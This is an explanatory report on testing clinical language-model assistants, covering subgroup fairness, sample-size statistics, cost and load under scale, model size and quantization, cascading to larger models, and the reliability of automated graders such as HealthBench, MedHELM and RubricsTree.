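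Adding a label can also change an answer just because it makes the case longer. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) compares each case with a version that has one extra phrase, for example about income or access to care. Bellibatlu and colleagues reduce this problem by giving every version the same fields and a similar number of words, and they include a control version with a sham attribute.

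Even so, the objection limits what a label-change test can prove. If the answer changes consistently in one direction, the label influences the model, however odd the patient. But even if the answer doesn't change, real patients in that group may still get worse advice because their records are shorter, their symptoms less typical or their questions harder to understand.

### When the label should change the care

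Sex, age and ancestry sometimes matter medically, so giving different patients the same answer is not always fair. For the diabetes assistant, clinicians might agree on a list like the following before the test.

| What differs | Decision | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Man or woman, aged 70 | First medicines | Same advice |
| Man or woman, aged 30 | GLP-1 receptor agonist | Ask the woman about pregnancy plans and contraception first |
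| White or South Asian family background | Weight at which to discuss obesity treatment | Lower threshold for the South Asian patient |
| High or low income | Kidney test | Same test |
| Sighted or blind | Home glucose monitoring | Same targets, but a device that reads results aloud |

The list needs regular review because medical opinion changes. Laboratories used to adjust estimates of kidney function for Black patients, but specialist bodies in the United States recommended ending the adjustment in 2021. An assistant that still makes it could overestimate a Black patient's kidney function and miss a reason to change treatment.

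Researchers often leave justified differences between patient groups out of their bias analyses. In the triage study, Young and Matthews excluded obstetric cases and did not swap the gender in 22 other cases tied to the patient's sex. Bellibatlu and colleagues use a list of medically justified differences, fixed in advance, that they do not count as bias. This prevents false claims of bias, but the excluded cases still need their own paired test.

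When several answers are acceptable, a model can be unfair without ever being wrong. If a patient could reasonably go to the emergency department now or see a doctor tomorrow, a model that always sends men now and women tomorrow gives acceptable advice each time, but women consistently wait longer. To detect this, clinicians first have to agree on the range of acceptable answers. Bellibatlu and colleagues plan to have an independent clinician judge this range without seeing the patient's group, but this work is unfinished. So far, one geriatrician has reviewed four draft ranges, two of them outside her specialty.

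### Small groups produce alarming scores by chance

If a model gets 80% of 50 patients right, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 50) ≈ 0.11

or about 11 percentage points either way. The lowest of many such scores will look even worse. Among 20 equally well-served groups, the lowest score will be about 1.87 standard errors below the true value on average. The table shows the result for a true accuracy of 80%.

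| Patients in each group | 95% margin of error | Typical lowest score among 20 groups |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±11 points | 69% |
| 200 | ±5.5 points | 75% |
| 1,000 | ±2.5 points | 78% |

This exposes a weakness in the diabetes assistant's specification, which requires every group with at least 200 test cases to score within 5 points of the average. If the assistant's true accuracy were 80% in each of 20 groups of 200 patients, it would still fail this requirement about half the time by chance. Raising the minimum to 1,000 patients per group would make these false failures very rare.

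A small test can also miss a real gap. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, the tool gave advice that was not urgent enough in 17.0% of responses for Black patients and 14.3% for white patients. The difference was not statistically significant, but the data are compatible with a true difference anywhere from about 8 percentage points fewer such errors for Black patients to 14 points more. In one case of diabetic ketoacidosis, the tool made this error in four of eight responses for the Black patient and one of eight for the white patient. If the race label had no effect, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 28% of the time, even if all 16 responses were independent.

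Repeating the same cases does not solve the problem. A referee in the study's *Peer Review File* pointed out that its 960 responses were not 960 separate tests, because most variations barely affected the result. One part of the pain study used only six cases. With so few, a standard test that treats each case as one observation cannot give a p-value below 0.031, however many times the model answers each case. That is too high to remain significant after correction for several comparisons.

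Testers need about 290 patients in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap between 80% and 70% accuracy. If they make 20 comparisons and correct for the number of tests, they need about 550 in each group. This is a practical reason to choose a few important comparisons in advance. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* recommends prespecified comparisons by age, sex, race and ethnicity. For the diabetes assistant, disability and income would be sensible additions. Testers can still look at other groups, but they should confirm any surprising result on new patients.

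Combinations of groups quickly become too small to test separately. Five age bands, two sexes, six ethnic groups and three income levels make 180 combinations, so even 10,000 patients would give an average of only 56 in each. Rare diseases are harder still, because finding 290 patients with a disease that affects one person in 2,000 takes the records of about 580,000 people.

### Combining patients from several hospitals

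Pooling data from several hospitals makes small groups larger, but it can also make a difference between hospitals look like a difference between groups. Suppose the assistant scores 90% at one of two hospitals and 70% at the other, with no difference between ethnic groups at either. If 80% of group A attends the first hospital and 80% of group B attends the second, the pooled scores are 86% for A and 74% for B.

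Group B does get worse advice overall, as the 12-point gap shows. But fixing this requires finding out what goes wrong at the second hospital, and adjusting the model's response to ethnicity would not help. Testers should therefore report both the pooled scores and a comparison of the groups within each hospital.

Statisticians can also use a multilevel model, which moves small groups' scores towards the average because those scores are less certain. Suppose the average is 80%, and groups' true scores typically differ from it by about 3 points. The best estimate for a group of 50 patients with an observed score of 69% is then about 78%. This prevents overreaction to chance results, but it could also hide a small group that the model serves badly, which can only be discovered by testing more patients from that group.

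Evaluators also have to define the groups the same way at every hospital. *CardioVascBench* (2026), which tests diagnosis from Chinese heart patients' records, includes charts of subgroup scores but cautions that a claim of fairness would also need clear group definitions, sample sizes and estimates of uncertainty.

### People who are missing from the records

Even a very large set of records leaves some people out. Li and colleagues used only cases of patients admitted to the hospital, and the mix of races and languages is not nationally representative. Records can also miss people who have no family doctor, avoid hospitals because of the cost, or cannot use an online service. Some patients do attend, but their ethnicity or disability is not recorded, so testers should report "not recorded" as a separate group.

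Suppose the diabetes assistant scores 85% on patients in the records, but the records omit 8% of the adults with diabetes in the area. Its score for the whole population would be 78% if it failed all of the missing people and 86% if it succeeded with all of them. The average is therefore fairly certain, but the worst-group score could be anything from 0% to 85%.

More data from the same hospitals cannot narrow that range. Testers would have to compare the patients in the test with census or disease-registry figures, identify who is missing, and recruit some of them, for example through community clinics, homeless shelters and disability organisations. They would also need results from several regions and enough people from each major group to rule out a harmful gap in performance.

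Until then, an accurate claim would name the population tested. The developers might say that the assistant performs within 5 points of its average for men and women in each age band at 12 named practices, and that they have not tested it on people without a family doctor. A health service could then decide whether to offer those people another way to get care or pay for the missing test first.

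## Does quality survive high volume and a limited budget?

A model can serve every group of patients well in a test of a few thousand cases but do worse once a whole health service uses it. Requests queue, managers cap spending, and engineers may respond by shortening the record the model reads or switching to a smaller model.

### What to measure as use grows

| Measure | What to record | How it can mislead |
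|---|---|---|
| Answers per hour | Completed answers in the busiest hour | A daily average hides Monday morning |
| Waiting time | Time to the full answer, for the typical request and the slowest 5% | A short average can include waits of several minutes |
| Cost per patient | All model calls, retries, hardware and staff time | The price of one model call leaves out the nurse who checks the answer |
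| Failure to complete | Requests that end without a usable answer | Leaving these out raises the accuracy |
| Accuracy at each load | The score on the same cases at low, normal and peak volume | A test at low volume may miss errors that appear only at peak |

Suppose the diabetes assistant receives 1,000 requests in a busy hour and answers 900, 855 of them correctly. Its accuracy is 95% if testers count only the requests it answered, but 85.5% if they count every request. These figures, and the later ones about the assistant, are illustrative.

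Waiting times rise steeply near full capacity. In the simplest queueing model, where requests arrive at random and a single server answers them one at a time, the average time from request to answer is

1 / (capacity − arrivals)

If a server can answer 100 requests an hour, the average response time is 1.2 minutes at 50 requests an hour, 6 minutes at 90 and 30 minutes at 98. Real servers process several requests together, so their figures differ, but a test at half capacity would still miss most of the delay that occurs near full capacity.

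Staff time can cost far more than computing. If an answer costs 2 pence to generate and a nurse paid £30 an hour takes two minutes to check it, the check costs £1. A cheaper model could therefore raise the total cost if its answers take longer to check.

Accuracy matters most, because at 100,000 answers a day, one serious error per 1,000 answers is 100 serious errors a day. If clinicians catch 90, they still miss 10. By the rule of three, testers need about 3,000 cases without a serious error to show that the rate is below one in 1,000. With only 500 cases, they could not reliably distinguish that rate from one twice as high, which would add 100 serious errors a day.

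### Eighty tasks in one conversation

Klang, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Orchestrated multi agents sustain accuracy under clinical-scale workloads*, gave models batches of 5 to 80 clinical tasks, which involved finding research abstracts, extracting facts from discharge notes or calculating doses. The models worked as agents, meaning they could decide to use tools such as a search engine or a calculator. In one design, a single agent received the whole batch, while in the other, a controller gave each task to a separate worker and merged the answers.

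| | One agent, 5 tasks | One agent, 80 tasks | Separate workers, 5 tasks | Separate workers, 80 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, four models combined | 73.1% | 16.6% | 90.6% | 65.3% |
| Text processed by GPT-4.1-mini (tokens) | 25,000 | 3.9 million | 3,700 | 60,000 |

The gap in accuracy was statistically significant for all batches of more than ten tasks. GPT-4.1-mini did much better than the combined figures suggest. Its accuracy stayed above 91% at every batch size with separate workers, but fell from 96% to 33.9% when it worked as a single agent.

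The single agent used so many tokens because it rereads the conversation at each step, and a larger batch has both more steps and a longer conversation. If both grew in proportion to the number of tasks, 16 times as many tasks would take 256 times as many tokens, but the actual increase was 156-fold. With separate workers, each task took about 750 tokens regardless of batch size.

Separate workers were slower on small batches. GPT-4.1-mini took three times as long as the single agent on five tasks, but only about a third as long on 80. (The article gives the times in seconds, which would make the slowest batch last 100 hours. Milliseconds are more plausible and would make it six minutes.)

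Each worker receives only one task, so its accuracy should not depend on how many other tasks there are. The fall in accuracy from 90.6% to 65.3% therefore probably comes from the controller, which has to hand out 80 tasks and collect the answers. An ordinary computer program could do that without a language model. Testing a system that used one would show whether hospitals need a team of agents or only need to send tasks one at a time.

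"Load" in this study means the number of tasks in one conversation. When 80 nurses each ask the diabetes assistant a question, the server normally handles 80 separate conversations. These compete for computing time, but the model answers each question without the other 79 in its input. The results are more relevant to a job such as checking 80 records overnight, which could be done in one conversation. Using a separate conversation for each record would also reduce the risk that one patient's result ends up in another patient's answer.

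In an earlier study by the same group, *A strategy for cost-effective large language model use at health system-scale* (2024), two models handled up to 50 tasks in one prompt, which cut costs by up to 17 times. Combining tasks saves the most when they share the same text. Ten questions of 100 tokens about a 3,000-token record take 31,000 tokens if the model rereads the record for each question, but only 4,000 if it answers them all together. But models can only handle a limited number of questions at once. *Generative AI costs in large healthcare systems, an example in revenue cycle* describes tests in which the performance of even larger models deteriorated at around 50 tasks.

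The models in the 2026 load test are now old, and newer ones may handle larger batches. But extra agents can still add a lot of overhead with a newer model. *OpenAI single-agent LLM architecture reduces computational overhead relative to multi-agent orchestration* compares the two designs on simulated decisions about a Mars rover. With GPT-5.5, several agents took 35.6 seconds per decision and did no better overall than a single agent, which took 6.1 seconds. In that test, several specialist agents worked on the same problem, whereas each agent in the clinical test had its own. Splitting up unrelated tasks can save money, but adding agents to one patient's case is worthwhile only if the answers improve enough to justify the extra computation.

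The input to a single task can also grow. *Large language models are poor clinical administrators* (Klang, Sorin and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on tables of emergency visits in 25 sizes, ranging from 5 to 25 rows and 5 to 25 columns. A similar range of sizes would suit tests of the diabetes assistant, because a patient with 20 years of blood tests has a much longer table than someone newly diagnosed.

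### How large does the model have to be?

A larger model needs more memory, and memory largely determines which computers can run it. Each parameter usually takes up 16 bits, or two bytes, so a model with 70 billion parameters needs about 140 gigabytes (GB) before it processes any text. Compressing each parameter to 4 bits reduces this to about 35 GB but may make the model less accurate.

In *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records*, Saukkoriipi, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) measured both effects. They used 1,664 questions with expert answers about the records of 183 patients who had undergone breast cancer screening, diagnosis or treatment. They ran fourteen models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, on local computers and gave each model the full records. The table shows six of the models.

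| Model | Accuracy | Peak memory | Seconds per question | Accuracy at 4 bits | Peak memory at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 95.3% | 148 GB | 1.2–19.7 | 92.1% | 54 GB |
| Qwen3 30B | 95.1% | 62 GB | 2.7–8.9 | 94.1% | 21 GB |
| DeepSeek R1-Distill-Llama 70B | 94.8% | 148 GB | 18.7–153.3 | 81.3% | 54 GB |
| Gemma 3 27B | 92.7% | 72 GB | 0.7–16.6 | 92.5% | 36 GB |
| Qwen3 4B | 91.1% | 15 GB | 0.2–2.7 | 85.3% | 10 GB |
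| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.9% | 23 GB | 0.2–2.7 | 72.6% | 13 GB |

Qwen3 30B was about as accurate as the best 70-billion-parameter model and used less than half the memory. The smallest Qwen model beat a Llama model twice its size by 11 points, so size is a poor guide to accuracy when the models come from different developers. The DeepSeek model, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, took up to two and a half minutes per question and was no more accurate than Llama 3.1 70B.

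Even the best model would make many errors at high volume. Clinicians reviewed its wrong answers and found that 2.9% of all its answers contained a clinically significant error, which would be 29 a day at 1,000 questions a day. A model's average accuracy can also be higher than its accuracy on hard questions. Accuracy on whether a patient had received drug treatment before surgery ranged from 4.7% to 98.7%, depending on the model.

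Models can fail suddenly on long records, which a test on short records would not reveal. Llama-Poro-2, a 70-billion-parameter model with extra Finnish training, scored 92.6% on the shortest quarter of the records and 6.2% on the longest, many of which exceeded its input limit.

Compression had erratic effects. Storing models at 8 bits lowered accuracy to 65.1% for Llama 3.1 70B and 11.2% for the DeepSeek model, although 8 bits should do less damage than 4. *Do We Need the Largest LLMs for Every Clinical Decision?* (Lazem and Teahan, 2026) traced a similar failure to software. A common 8-bit method converts some numbers to a format that two of the large Llama models in that study could not handle, which made their output useless. The same fault may explain the Finnish results, where the worst 8-bit losses were all in Llama-based models. A hospital should test the exact compressed version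 it plans to run.

### Small models do well on narrow tasks

Small models did much worse in a Swiss hospital than Qwen3 4B did in Finland. In *"Small" Large Language Models in the Hospital*, Xu, Pythoud and colleagues (2026) tested six models with 8 to 24 billion parameters on seven tasks using French-language records at Lausanne University Hospital. The models ran on three older graphics processors.

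In the simplest task, the researchers hid two sentences in discharge letters, "The dinosaur is called Jackson" and "Jackson is purple", and asked the models for the dinosaur's colour. Llama 3.1 8B had an F-score of 99.8%. The models performed poorly on realistic tasks. The best F-score for finding side effects of cancer immunotherapy was 35%, and clinicians were generally dissatisfied with or neutral about the models' patient-friendly summaries and clinical advice. One medically trained model invented content in 55% of its translations.

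The models in Lausanne were older than Qwen3 4B, and they received instructions without examples. Some samples were also small, with 20 letters for translation and 14 for patient-friendly summaries. Running a newer small model on the Lausanne tasks would show how much of the difference comes from the models and how much from harder tasks.

For one of the tasks, finding identifying details, the hospital already had an older and much smaller language model trained specifically for it. That model scored 0.94, compared with 0.34 for the best of the six. *Generative AI costs in large healthcare systems* similarly reports that local models built for individual tasks did better than large language models.

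Training on a hospital's own text can have the same effect on a larger set of tasks. *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations* presents Lang1, a family of models trained partly on records from NYU Langone. After further training on tasks such as predicting readmission and insurance denials, the version with 1 billion parameters beat general models up to 70 times larger that had received the same kind of further training. These tasks have known outcomes to learn from, whereas advice on diabetes treatment often has several acceptable answers. A clinic could use a small trained model to find kidney results in letters and a larger one to write the advice.

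A hospital can also use more computing time on each answer instead of buying a larger model. *The economics of accuracy for medical reasoning with large language models* (Bhattacharyya and Kamabattula, 2026) compared versions of Google's Gemma with 1, 4 and 27 billion parameters, and medically trained versions of the larger two. On 7,663 multiple-choice questions, the medical 27-billion-parameter model scored 59.9% when it answered directly and 80.1% when it was made to reason for at least 1,024 tokens. The smallest model got worse when told to reason step by step, falling from 34.6% to 27.7%.

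The results changed when the model received the research abstract that contained the answer. The general 4-billion-parameter model, with at least 128 tokens of reasoning, scored 76.0%, about the same as the medical 27-billion-parameter model answering directly (74.7%). Long reasoning lowered the larger model's score from 77.4% to 70.1%, apparently because the extra reasoning replaced correct answers with wrong ones. A clinic that gives the diabetes assistant the right guideline could therefore pay for more reasoning and get worse advice. The evidence comes from one family of models and from a method that forces a model to keep reasoning after it would have stopped, so the best amount of reasoning may differ for other models.

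### Sending only the doubtful cases to a larger model

A clinic does not have to use the same model for every case. If a cheap model answers first and passes on the cases it is unsure about, the average cost per case is

cheap model's cost + share passed on × expensive model's cost

If the cheap model costs 1 unit per case, the expensive one costs 20, and the cheap one passes 20% of cases to the expensive one, the average cost per case is 1 + 0.2 × 20 = 5 units, a quarter of the cost of sending every case to the expensive model. If more complex patients raise the share passed on to 50%, the average rises to 11 units. Waiting times also become uneven. If the cheap model takes 2 seconds and the expensive one takes 20, the average wait is 6 seconds when 20% of cases are passed on, but one patient in five waits 22 seconds.

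The difficulty is in deciding which answers to trust. Lazem and Teahan propose a method called CERTA and tested it on eleven models. The cheap model was a compressed copy, usually at 4 bits, and the expensive one was the same model at full precision. Each decision was whether to accept or reject a piece of information that another model had extracted from a patient's case summary. The method works as follows:

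1. Run both versions on the same decisions and record where they disagree. The study used 2,500 decisions from 2,484 patients.
2. Measure the compressed model's confidence in each decision, as the gap between its scores for "accept" and "reject".
3. Using only half of the decisions, find the lowest confidence threshold that keeps disagreement at or below 5%. The upper confidence limit has to meet this target, so a lucky sample is not enough.
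4. Test the threshold on the other half, which comes from different patients. The compressed model decides the cases above the threshold, and the full model decides the rest.

At the 5% target, disagreement on the new patients was at most 3.9% for every model. But when the compressed version of OpenBioLLM-70B rejected something, the full version disagreed 17.4% of the time. Its rejections were so rare that they hardly affected the average. Problems with rejections may be hard to notice because rejections remove information.

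A single threshold can fail when the mix of cases changes, because

overall disagreement = share accepted × disagreement on accepted + share rejected × disagreement on rejected

Suppose the two versions disagree on 2% of acceptances and 17% of rejections. If 7% of decisions are rejections, overall disagreement is about 3%. If 40% are, it is 8%, even though the model has not changed. (A change in how common a disease is affects the reliability of alarms in a similar way.)

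Lazem and Teahan therefore set separate thresholds for acceptances and rejections. When they varied the proportions of the two, disagreement could exceed the 5% target with a single threshold but stayed within it with separate ones. However, separate thresholds sent more cases to the full model. Three of the eleven models had to refer all of their rejections, and overall the models referred between 1.1% and 20.2% of decisions.

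Setting a threshold also requires enough examples of each kind of decision. With the study's settings, even a model that never disagreed would need about 135 rejections to meet the 5% target, but BioMistral-7B had only four. Disagreement can go unnoticed in a small group of patients.

The method controls agreement with the full model, which may itself be wrong. If the full model makes the wrong decision in 10% of the cases that the compressed model keeps, and the two always agree on those cases, the compressed model will also be wrong in 10%. If they disagree on 5% of those cases, the compressed model's error rate could be anywhere from 5% to 15%. The researchers also created most of the test's rejections artificially, by swapping in a wrong answer or category. Real extraction errors may be subtler.

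The savings are mostly in memory. Qwen2.5-72B needed 146 GB at full precision and 43 GB when compressed, but the full model has to stay available for the cases the compressed model passes on to it. Large models compressed this way handled about five prompts a second, compared with about nine for uncompressed versions. The study's cost measure also leaves out the compressed model's work on the cases it passes on. Including that work raises the cost for the model that passes on the most cases from 40% to 45% of the full model's cost.

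The diabetes assistant could use the method directly for yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a letter contains a valid kidney result. For written advice, it would need another measure of confidence and a rule for when two answers disagree. Its developers would also have to set the thresholds again for each new kind of decision.

### Many users, few measurements of quality

Claims that personalised systems can scale often go untested. Althobaiti and Jun (2026), in *Overview of RAG-based and LLM-based approaches to personalization in healthcare AI applications*, selected 20 studies from 427 records, including only studies that reported measurable results. They found that relatively few directly evaluated invented content, patient safety, validation by clinicians or robustness in deployment. Most systems adapted their answers to retrieved documents but did little to adapt them to the patient.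 The review is small and one researcher did most of the screening, but there is little evidence that a system scales if nobody has tested it in deployment.

*Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) describes an assistant in wide use at Cliniques universitaires Saint-Luc, a hospital in Brussels. The assistant reads a patient's record and answers staff questions, using the model Qwen3-235B on the hospital's own server. In a one-month pilot with 28 doctors, 18 used it daily and five stopped after trying it. The hospital then offered it to all its doctors, nurses and students. Between May and October 2025, 1,028 people had 14,910 conversations with it, mostly to find information, summarise records and write notes.

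These figures are good evidence that staff will use such a tool. Griot and colleagues classed 561 people (55%) as using it at least weekly, but they counted from each person's first use, so someone who joined in the final week needed only one conversation to qualify. People averaged about 15 conversations each over the five months.

The rollout provides little evidence about performance under heavy load. Users sent about 127 messages a day, and the server can handle about two requests a second. If each message took one request, the server could process a day's messages in about a minute.

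Low use also raises the cost per conversation. Spread over four years at the same rate of use, the $400,000 server costs about $3 per conversation, before electricity and staff. The true figure is lower because the hospital also uses the server for research and other projects. Griot and colleagues estimate that smaller models could run on hardware costing less than $50,000, which would reduce the cost to about 37 cents per conversation by the same calculation.

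There is much less evidence about quality. The researchers designed the study to test feasibility and adoption, so they did not measure patient outcomes or time saved. Users rated 5.8% of answers in the pilot but fewer than 1% after the full rollout, with 90 positive ratings and 100 negative ones. People who rate answers are not typical users, so this does not mean that half the answers were bad. The ratings would also miss most errors. If 1% of answers had contained a serious error, about 200 answers would have been affected, and users rating at random would have rated about two of them.

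The comments in the pilot were still useful because they revealed two problems that an accuracy test on complete records would have missed. Doctors reported that pathology results were missing, which the hospital traced to a fault in how its system indexed them, and one doctor had waited three minutes without getting an answer.

Griot and colleagues suggest that hospitals check a systematic sample of conversations instead of relying on ratings. Marking large numbers of answers is difficult, but even a modest sample would help. If clinicians marked 200 answers from the busiest hours and 200 from the quietest, and about 90% were acceptable, the hospital could measure the difference in the share of acceptable answers between the two periods to within about 6 percentage points.

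## Can open-ended answers be graded reliably in large numbers?

Clinicians can mark 400 conversations from one hospital, but many tests produce far more answers. *InclusionMed* ran 22 models on 525 cases eight times, which produced 92,400 answers. At three minutes per answer, marking them all would take one clinician 4,620 hours, or more than two and a half years of full-time work. A simple answer key doesn't help, because personalised advice has no single right wording. Two good replies to a patient who is afraid of insulin may not have a sentence in common. Developers therefore often use an automated grader, a language model that marks another model's answers, but these graders make mistakes.

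### How HealthBench marks an answer

OpenAI built HealthBench with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries. They wrote 48,562 criteria for its 5,000 conversations, about ten for each. Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, which documents a public version of the test, explains the marking with the example of a 45-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes. Her doctor wants her to start insulin, but she is scared of needles and worried about low blood sugar.

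| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Explains why she may need insulin | +5 |
| Explains how to monitor safety | +7 |
| Addresses her fear of needles | +6 |
| Tells her to consult her doctor about doses | +4 |
| Invents clinical information | −8 |
| Is too technical | −2 |

The marking works as follows:

1. Physicians write criteria for the conversation and give each one positive or negative points.
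2. The model under test writes a reply.
3. The grader checks the reply against one criterion at a time and records "met" or "not met".
4. A program adds up the points and divides them by the highest possible total, here 22.

A reply that meets the four positive criteria and makes neither mistake scores 100%. If it also invents a fact, it scores 14/22, or 64%. A reply that invents nothing but leaves out the safety monitoring scores 15/22, or 68%. Because the total hardly distinguishes an invented fact from an omission, developers should also count how many replies contain a serious error.

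Completeness accounts for 39% of HealthBench's criteria, accuracy for 33% and communication for only 8%. Such a scheme favours long replies, even if the grader makes no mistakes. *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (Bedi, Cui and colleagues, 2026) criticises HealthBench for rewarding exhaustive, risk-averse answers. Physicians who wrote replies without AI scored only 13 out of 100, which may reflect the length of their replies more than their medical knowledge.

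OpenAI compared the grader's decisions on whether replies met the criteria with physicians' decisions. The measure of agreement gives equal weight to "met" and "not met", so a grader can't score well by always choosing the more common one. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that agreement ranged from 0.57 to 0.71 between the grader and physicians, and from 0.57 to 0.73 among physicians. The grader therefore agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other, but neither level of agreement is high. HealthBench also has a "consensus" version, with 3,671 conversations and 34 kinds of behaviour on which physicians strongly agreed.

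### A different grader can change the score

OpenAI used GPT-4.1 as its grader. Inspect Evals reran parts of the test with a smaller one, GPT-4o mini.

| Model and test | Original result | Result with the smaller grader |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, all 5,000 conversations | 16 | 22 |
| GPT-4o, all 5,000 conversations | 32 | 32 |
| o3, 250 conversations | 60 | 50.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 250 hard conversations | 2 | 20.5 |
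| o1, error rate on 250 consensus conversations | 8% | 20.1% |

On the full set of 5,000 conversations, the gap between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o shrank from 16 points to 10. Both runs used every conversation, so the choice of conversations cannot explain the change. Differences in settings or software may explain some of the changes in the table, but a developer who saw only the new results could draw quite different conclusions about the models.

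General models scored 77 to 88 in the early-2026 comparison that TechTarget reported, well above o3's earlier 60. The scores are not directly comparable, because the newer comparison used only 500 HealthBench items. A fair ranking requires the same conversations, grader and marking instructions for every model.

### MedHELM's panel of graders

Bedi and colleagues designed MedHELM to cover the everyday work of healthcare. It sorts 121 tasks into 22 groups under five headings: clinical decisions, clinical notes, patient communication, research and administration. When 29 clinicians from 14 specialties placed the groups under these headings, they agreed with the researchers' choice 96.7% of the time. MedHELM's 37 benchmarks cover every group, and 14 of them are private, which helps keep the questions out of models' training data.

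Thirteen of the benchmarks require free-text answers. A panel of three language models rates each answer from 1 to 5 for accuracy, completeness and clarity. To validate the panel, 20 clinicians rated 56 answers by the same criteria. The table shows how closely each method agreed with the clinicians' ratings, with 1 meaning perfect agreement.

| Method | Agreement with clinicians |
|---|---|
| Panel of three models | 0.47 |
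| Other clinicians | 0.43 |
| BERTScore (similarity in meaning to a reference answer) | 0.44 |
| ROUGE-L (shared wording with a reference answer) | 0.36 |

Bedi and colleagues conclude that the panel agrees with clinicians more closely than clinicians agree with each other, and more closely than the text-similarity measures do. But with only 56 answers, the panel's true agreement could be from about 0.24 to 0.65 (if the figure behaves like an ordinary correlation), so the test cannot establish which method is best. Averaging three ratings also removes some random variation, which gives the panel an advantage over a single clinician.

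The panel's rankings of models changed little when Bedi and colleagues tried other combinations of graders. The rankings correlated above 0.85 on average, and the best and worst models stayed the same on 12 of the 13 benchmarks. But graders that share a blind spot would also produce stable rankings. The clarity ratings do little to distinguish models, because each grader's average was between 4.7 and 5.0 out of 5.

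The nine models in the study, including o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are now old. They scored highest on patient communication (0.76 to 0.89) and lowest on administration (0.53 to 0.63). Some of this difference may come from the marking, because a panel can give a mediocre letter 4 out of 5, whereas a billing code is either right or wrong. A health service therefore can't infer from the averages alone that a model is safer at writing to patients than at assigning codes.

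### Blind comparison by doctors

CLEVER uses practising doctors instead of automated graders. The doctors compare models' answers to the same clinical task without knowing which model wrote which, and choose the one they prefer. Kocaman proposed it because automated graders can favour their own answers and models may have trained on public test questions.

John Snow Labs' *Clinical Large Language Model Evaluation* reports that small specialised models beat a large general one in such a test. The company sells medical language models and employs Kocaman. Blinding stops doctors from favouring a brand, but a company can still choose tasks that suit its own products. An independent group could repeat the comparison with tasks of its own choosing.

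A preference also doesn't measure whether either answer is good enough, since a doctor can prefer the better of two unsafe answers. Testers could fix this by asking doctors whether they would send each answer to the patient. The doctors' workload is harder to reduce. Ten models make 45 pairs, so comparing every pair on 200 tasks would take 9,000 judgements, even with only one doctor per comparison.

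One doctor may not be enough to grade a model's answers reliably. Klug, Burger and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical Large Language Models in Intensive Care Medicine*, found only "fair" agreement between experts who rated a model's answers. A hospital choosing a diabetes assistant could use automated grading to narrow ten models to two, then have several doctors compare those two blind.

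### RubricsTree: one set of criteria for many questions

HealthBench's criteria apply only to the conversations physicians wrote them for. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google, developed RubricsTree to grade answers to new questions without writing new criteria. They built it for personal health agents, assistants that can look up a user's blood tests and data from wearable devices.

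One physician and eight health researchers and engineers reviewed about 4,000 real user questions and wrote more than 100 yes-or-no criteria. For example, a grader may check whether a reply mentions the user's high LDL cholesterol. Checking this leaves less to interpretation than rating a reply's "helpfulness" from 1 to 5.

The criteria form a tree, with broad skills at the top, narrower topics below and individual criteria at the ends of the branches. A language model called the router starts at the top and opens only the branches relevant to the user's question. For a question about sleep, it could skip the branch on cholesterol. Zhang and colleagues compared this method with two other ways of selecting criteria, using experts' selections as the standard.

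| How the router selects criteria | Accuracy | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|
| Compares the text of the question with each criterion | 61.3% | 3.2 |
| Asks a model about every criterion separately | 76.1% | 64.2 |
| Works down the tree | 80.6% | 5.6 |

The router has a serious weakness that the accuracy figure does not show. When experts chose criteria from scratch, the router found only 69% of them. This rose to 90% when experts instead corrected the router's list, but people who start from a suggested list may accept its omissions. A missing criterion can make a bad answer look good, because the answer cannot lose marks for a fault that nobody checks for. The developers of the diabetes assistant could reduce this risk by applying the criteria on emergencies and drug safety to every question.

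RubricsTree also sets the weights automatically. Each branch divides its weight equally among the branches or criteria directly below it:

weight of a criterion = 1/n₁ × 1/n₂ × … × 1/nₖ

where each n is the number of options at one level of the tree. Suppose a small tree has a safety branch with ten criteria and a communication branch with two (illustrative figures). Each branch gets half the total weight, so a safety criterion counts for 5% and a communication criterion for 25%. Failing to recognise an emergency would then cost a fifth as much as using an unfriendly tone. This method avoids arguments over weights, but clinicians would need to check that the result reflects how serious each error is.

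Zhang and colleagues then compared the grader's marks with those of six experts, one of them a physician. Agreement on overall scores was 0.876, compared with 0.291 for an earlier method based on broad principles. Agreement on individual criteria, after allowing for chance, was 0.787, compared with 0.431. The results suggest that the grader and the experts apply the criteria in much the same way, but they do not show that the criteria cover everything that matters to a patient.

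### Does the score fall when the answer gets worse?

A grader should give lower marks to worse answers. Zhang and colleagues tested this with 532 real questions. They removed or corrupted the information behind each answer and checked how often it scored lower than an answer based on correct information. The ranges for this frequency cover four kinds of question, such as those about symptoms.

| Change | Score fell with RubricsTree | Score fell with the earlier method |
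|---|---|---|
| Care instructions removed | 63–76% | 40–69% |
| Patient data removed | 67–89% | 23–36% |
| Unsafe instructions added | 94–97% | 56–71% |
| Patient data replaced with false values | 97–100% | 49–58% |

Random scoring would give the worse answer a lower score about half the time. The earlier method did hardly better than that when the patient data was false. When the data was removed, it did worse than random scoring, and the average score it gave rose by 12% to 15%. RubricsTree was much better at recognising both problems.

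However, corrupting the input does not guarantee a worse answer. The health agent might ignore an unsafe instruction, or give good general advice without the missing data. An unchanged score would then be correct. To test the grader alone, testers should edit the finished answer. They could change "stop metformin" to "continue metformin", or delete the warning to seek urgent care, and check whether the score falls. They should also make harmless edits, such as reordering sentences, and check that the score stays the same.

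Testing the grader on harmless edits is especially important here because Zhang and colleagues told it to treat every response as if it contained "a dangerous omission". That instruction may help it find real faults, but it could also make it fail good answers. A test that used only damaged answers would not reveal this.

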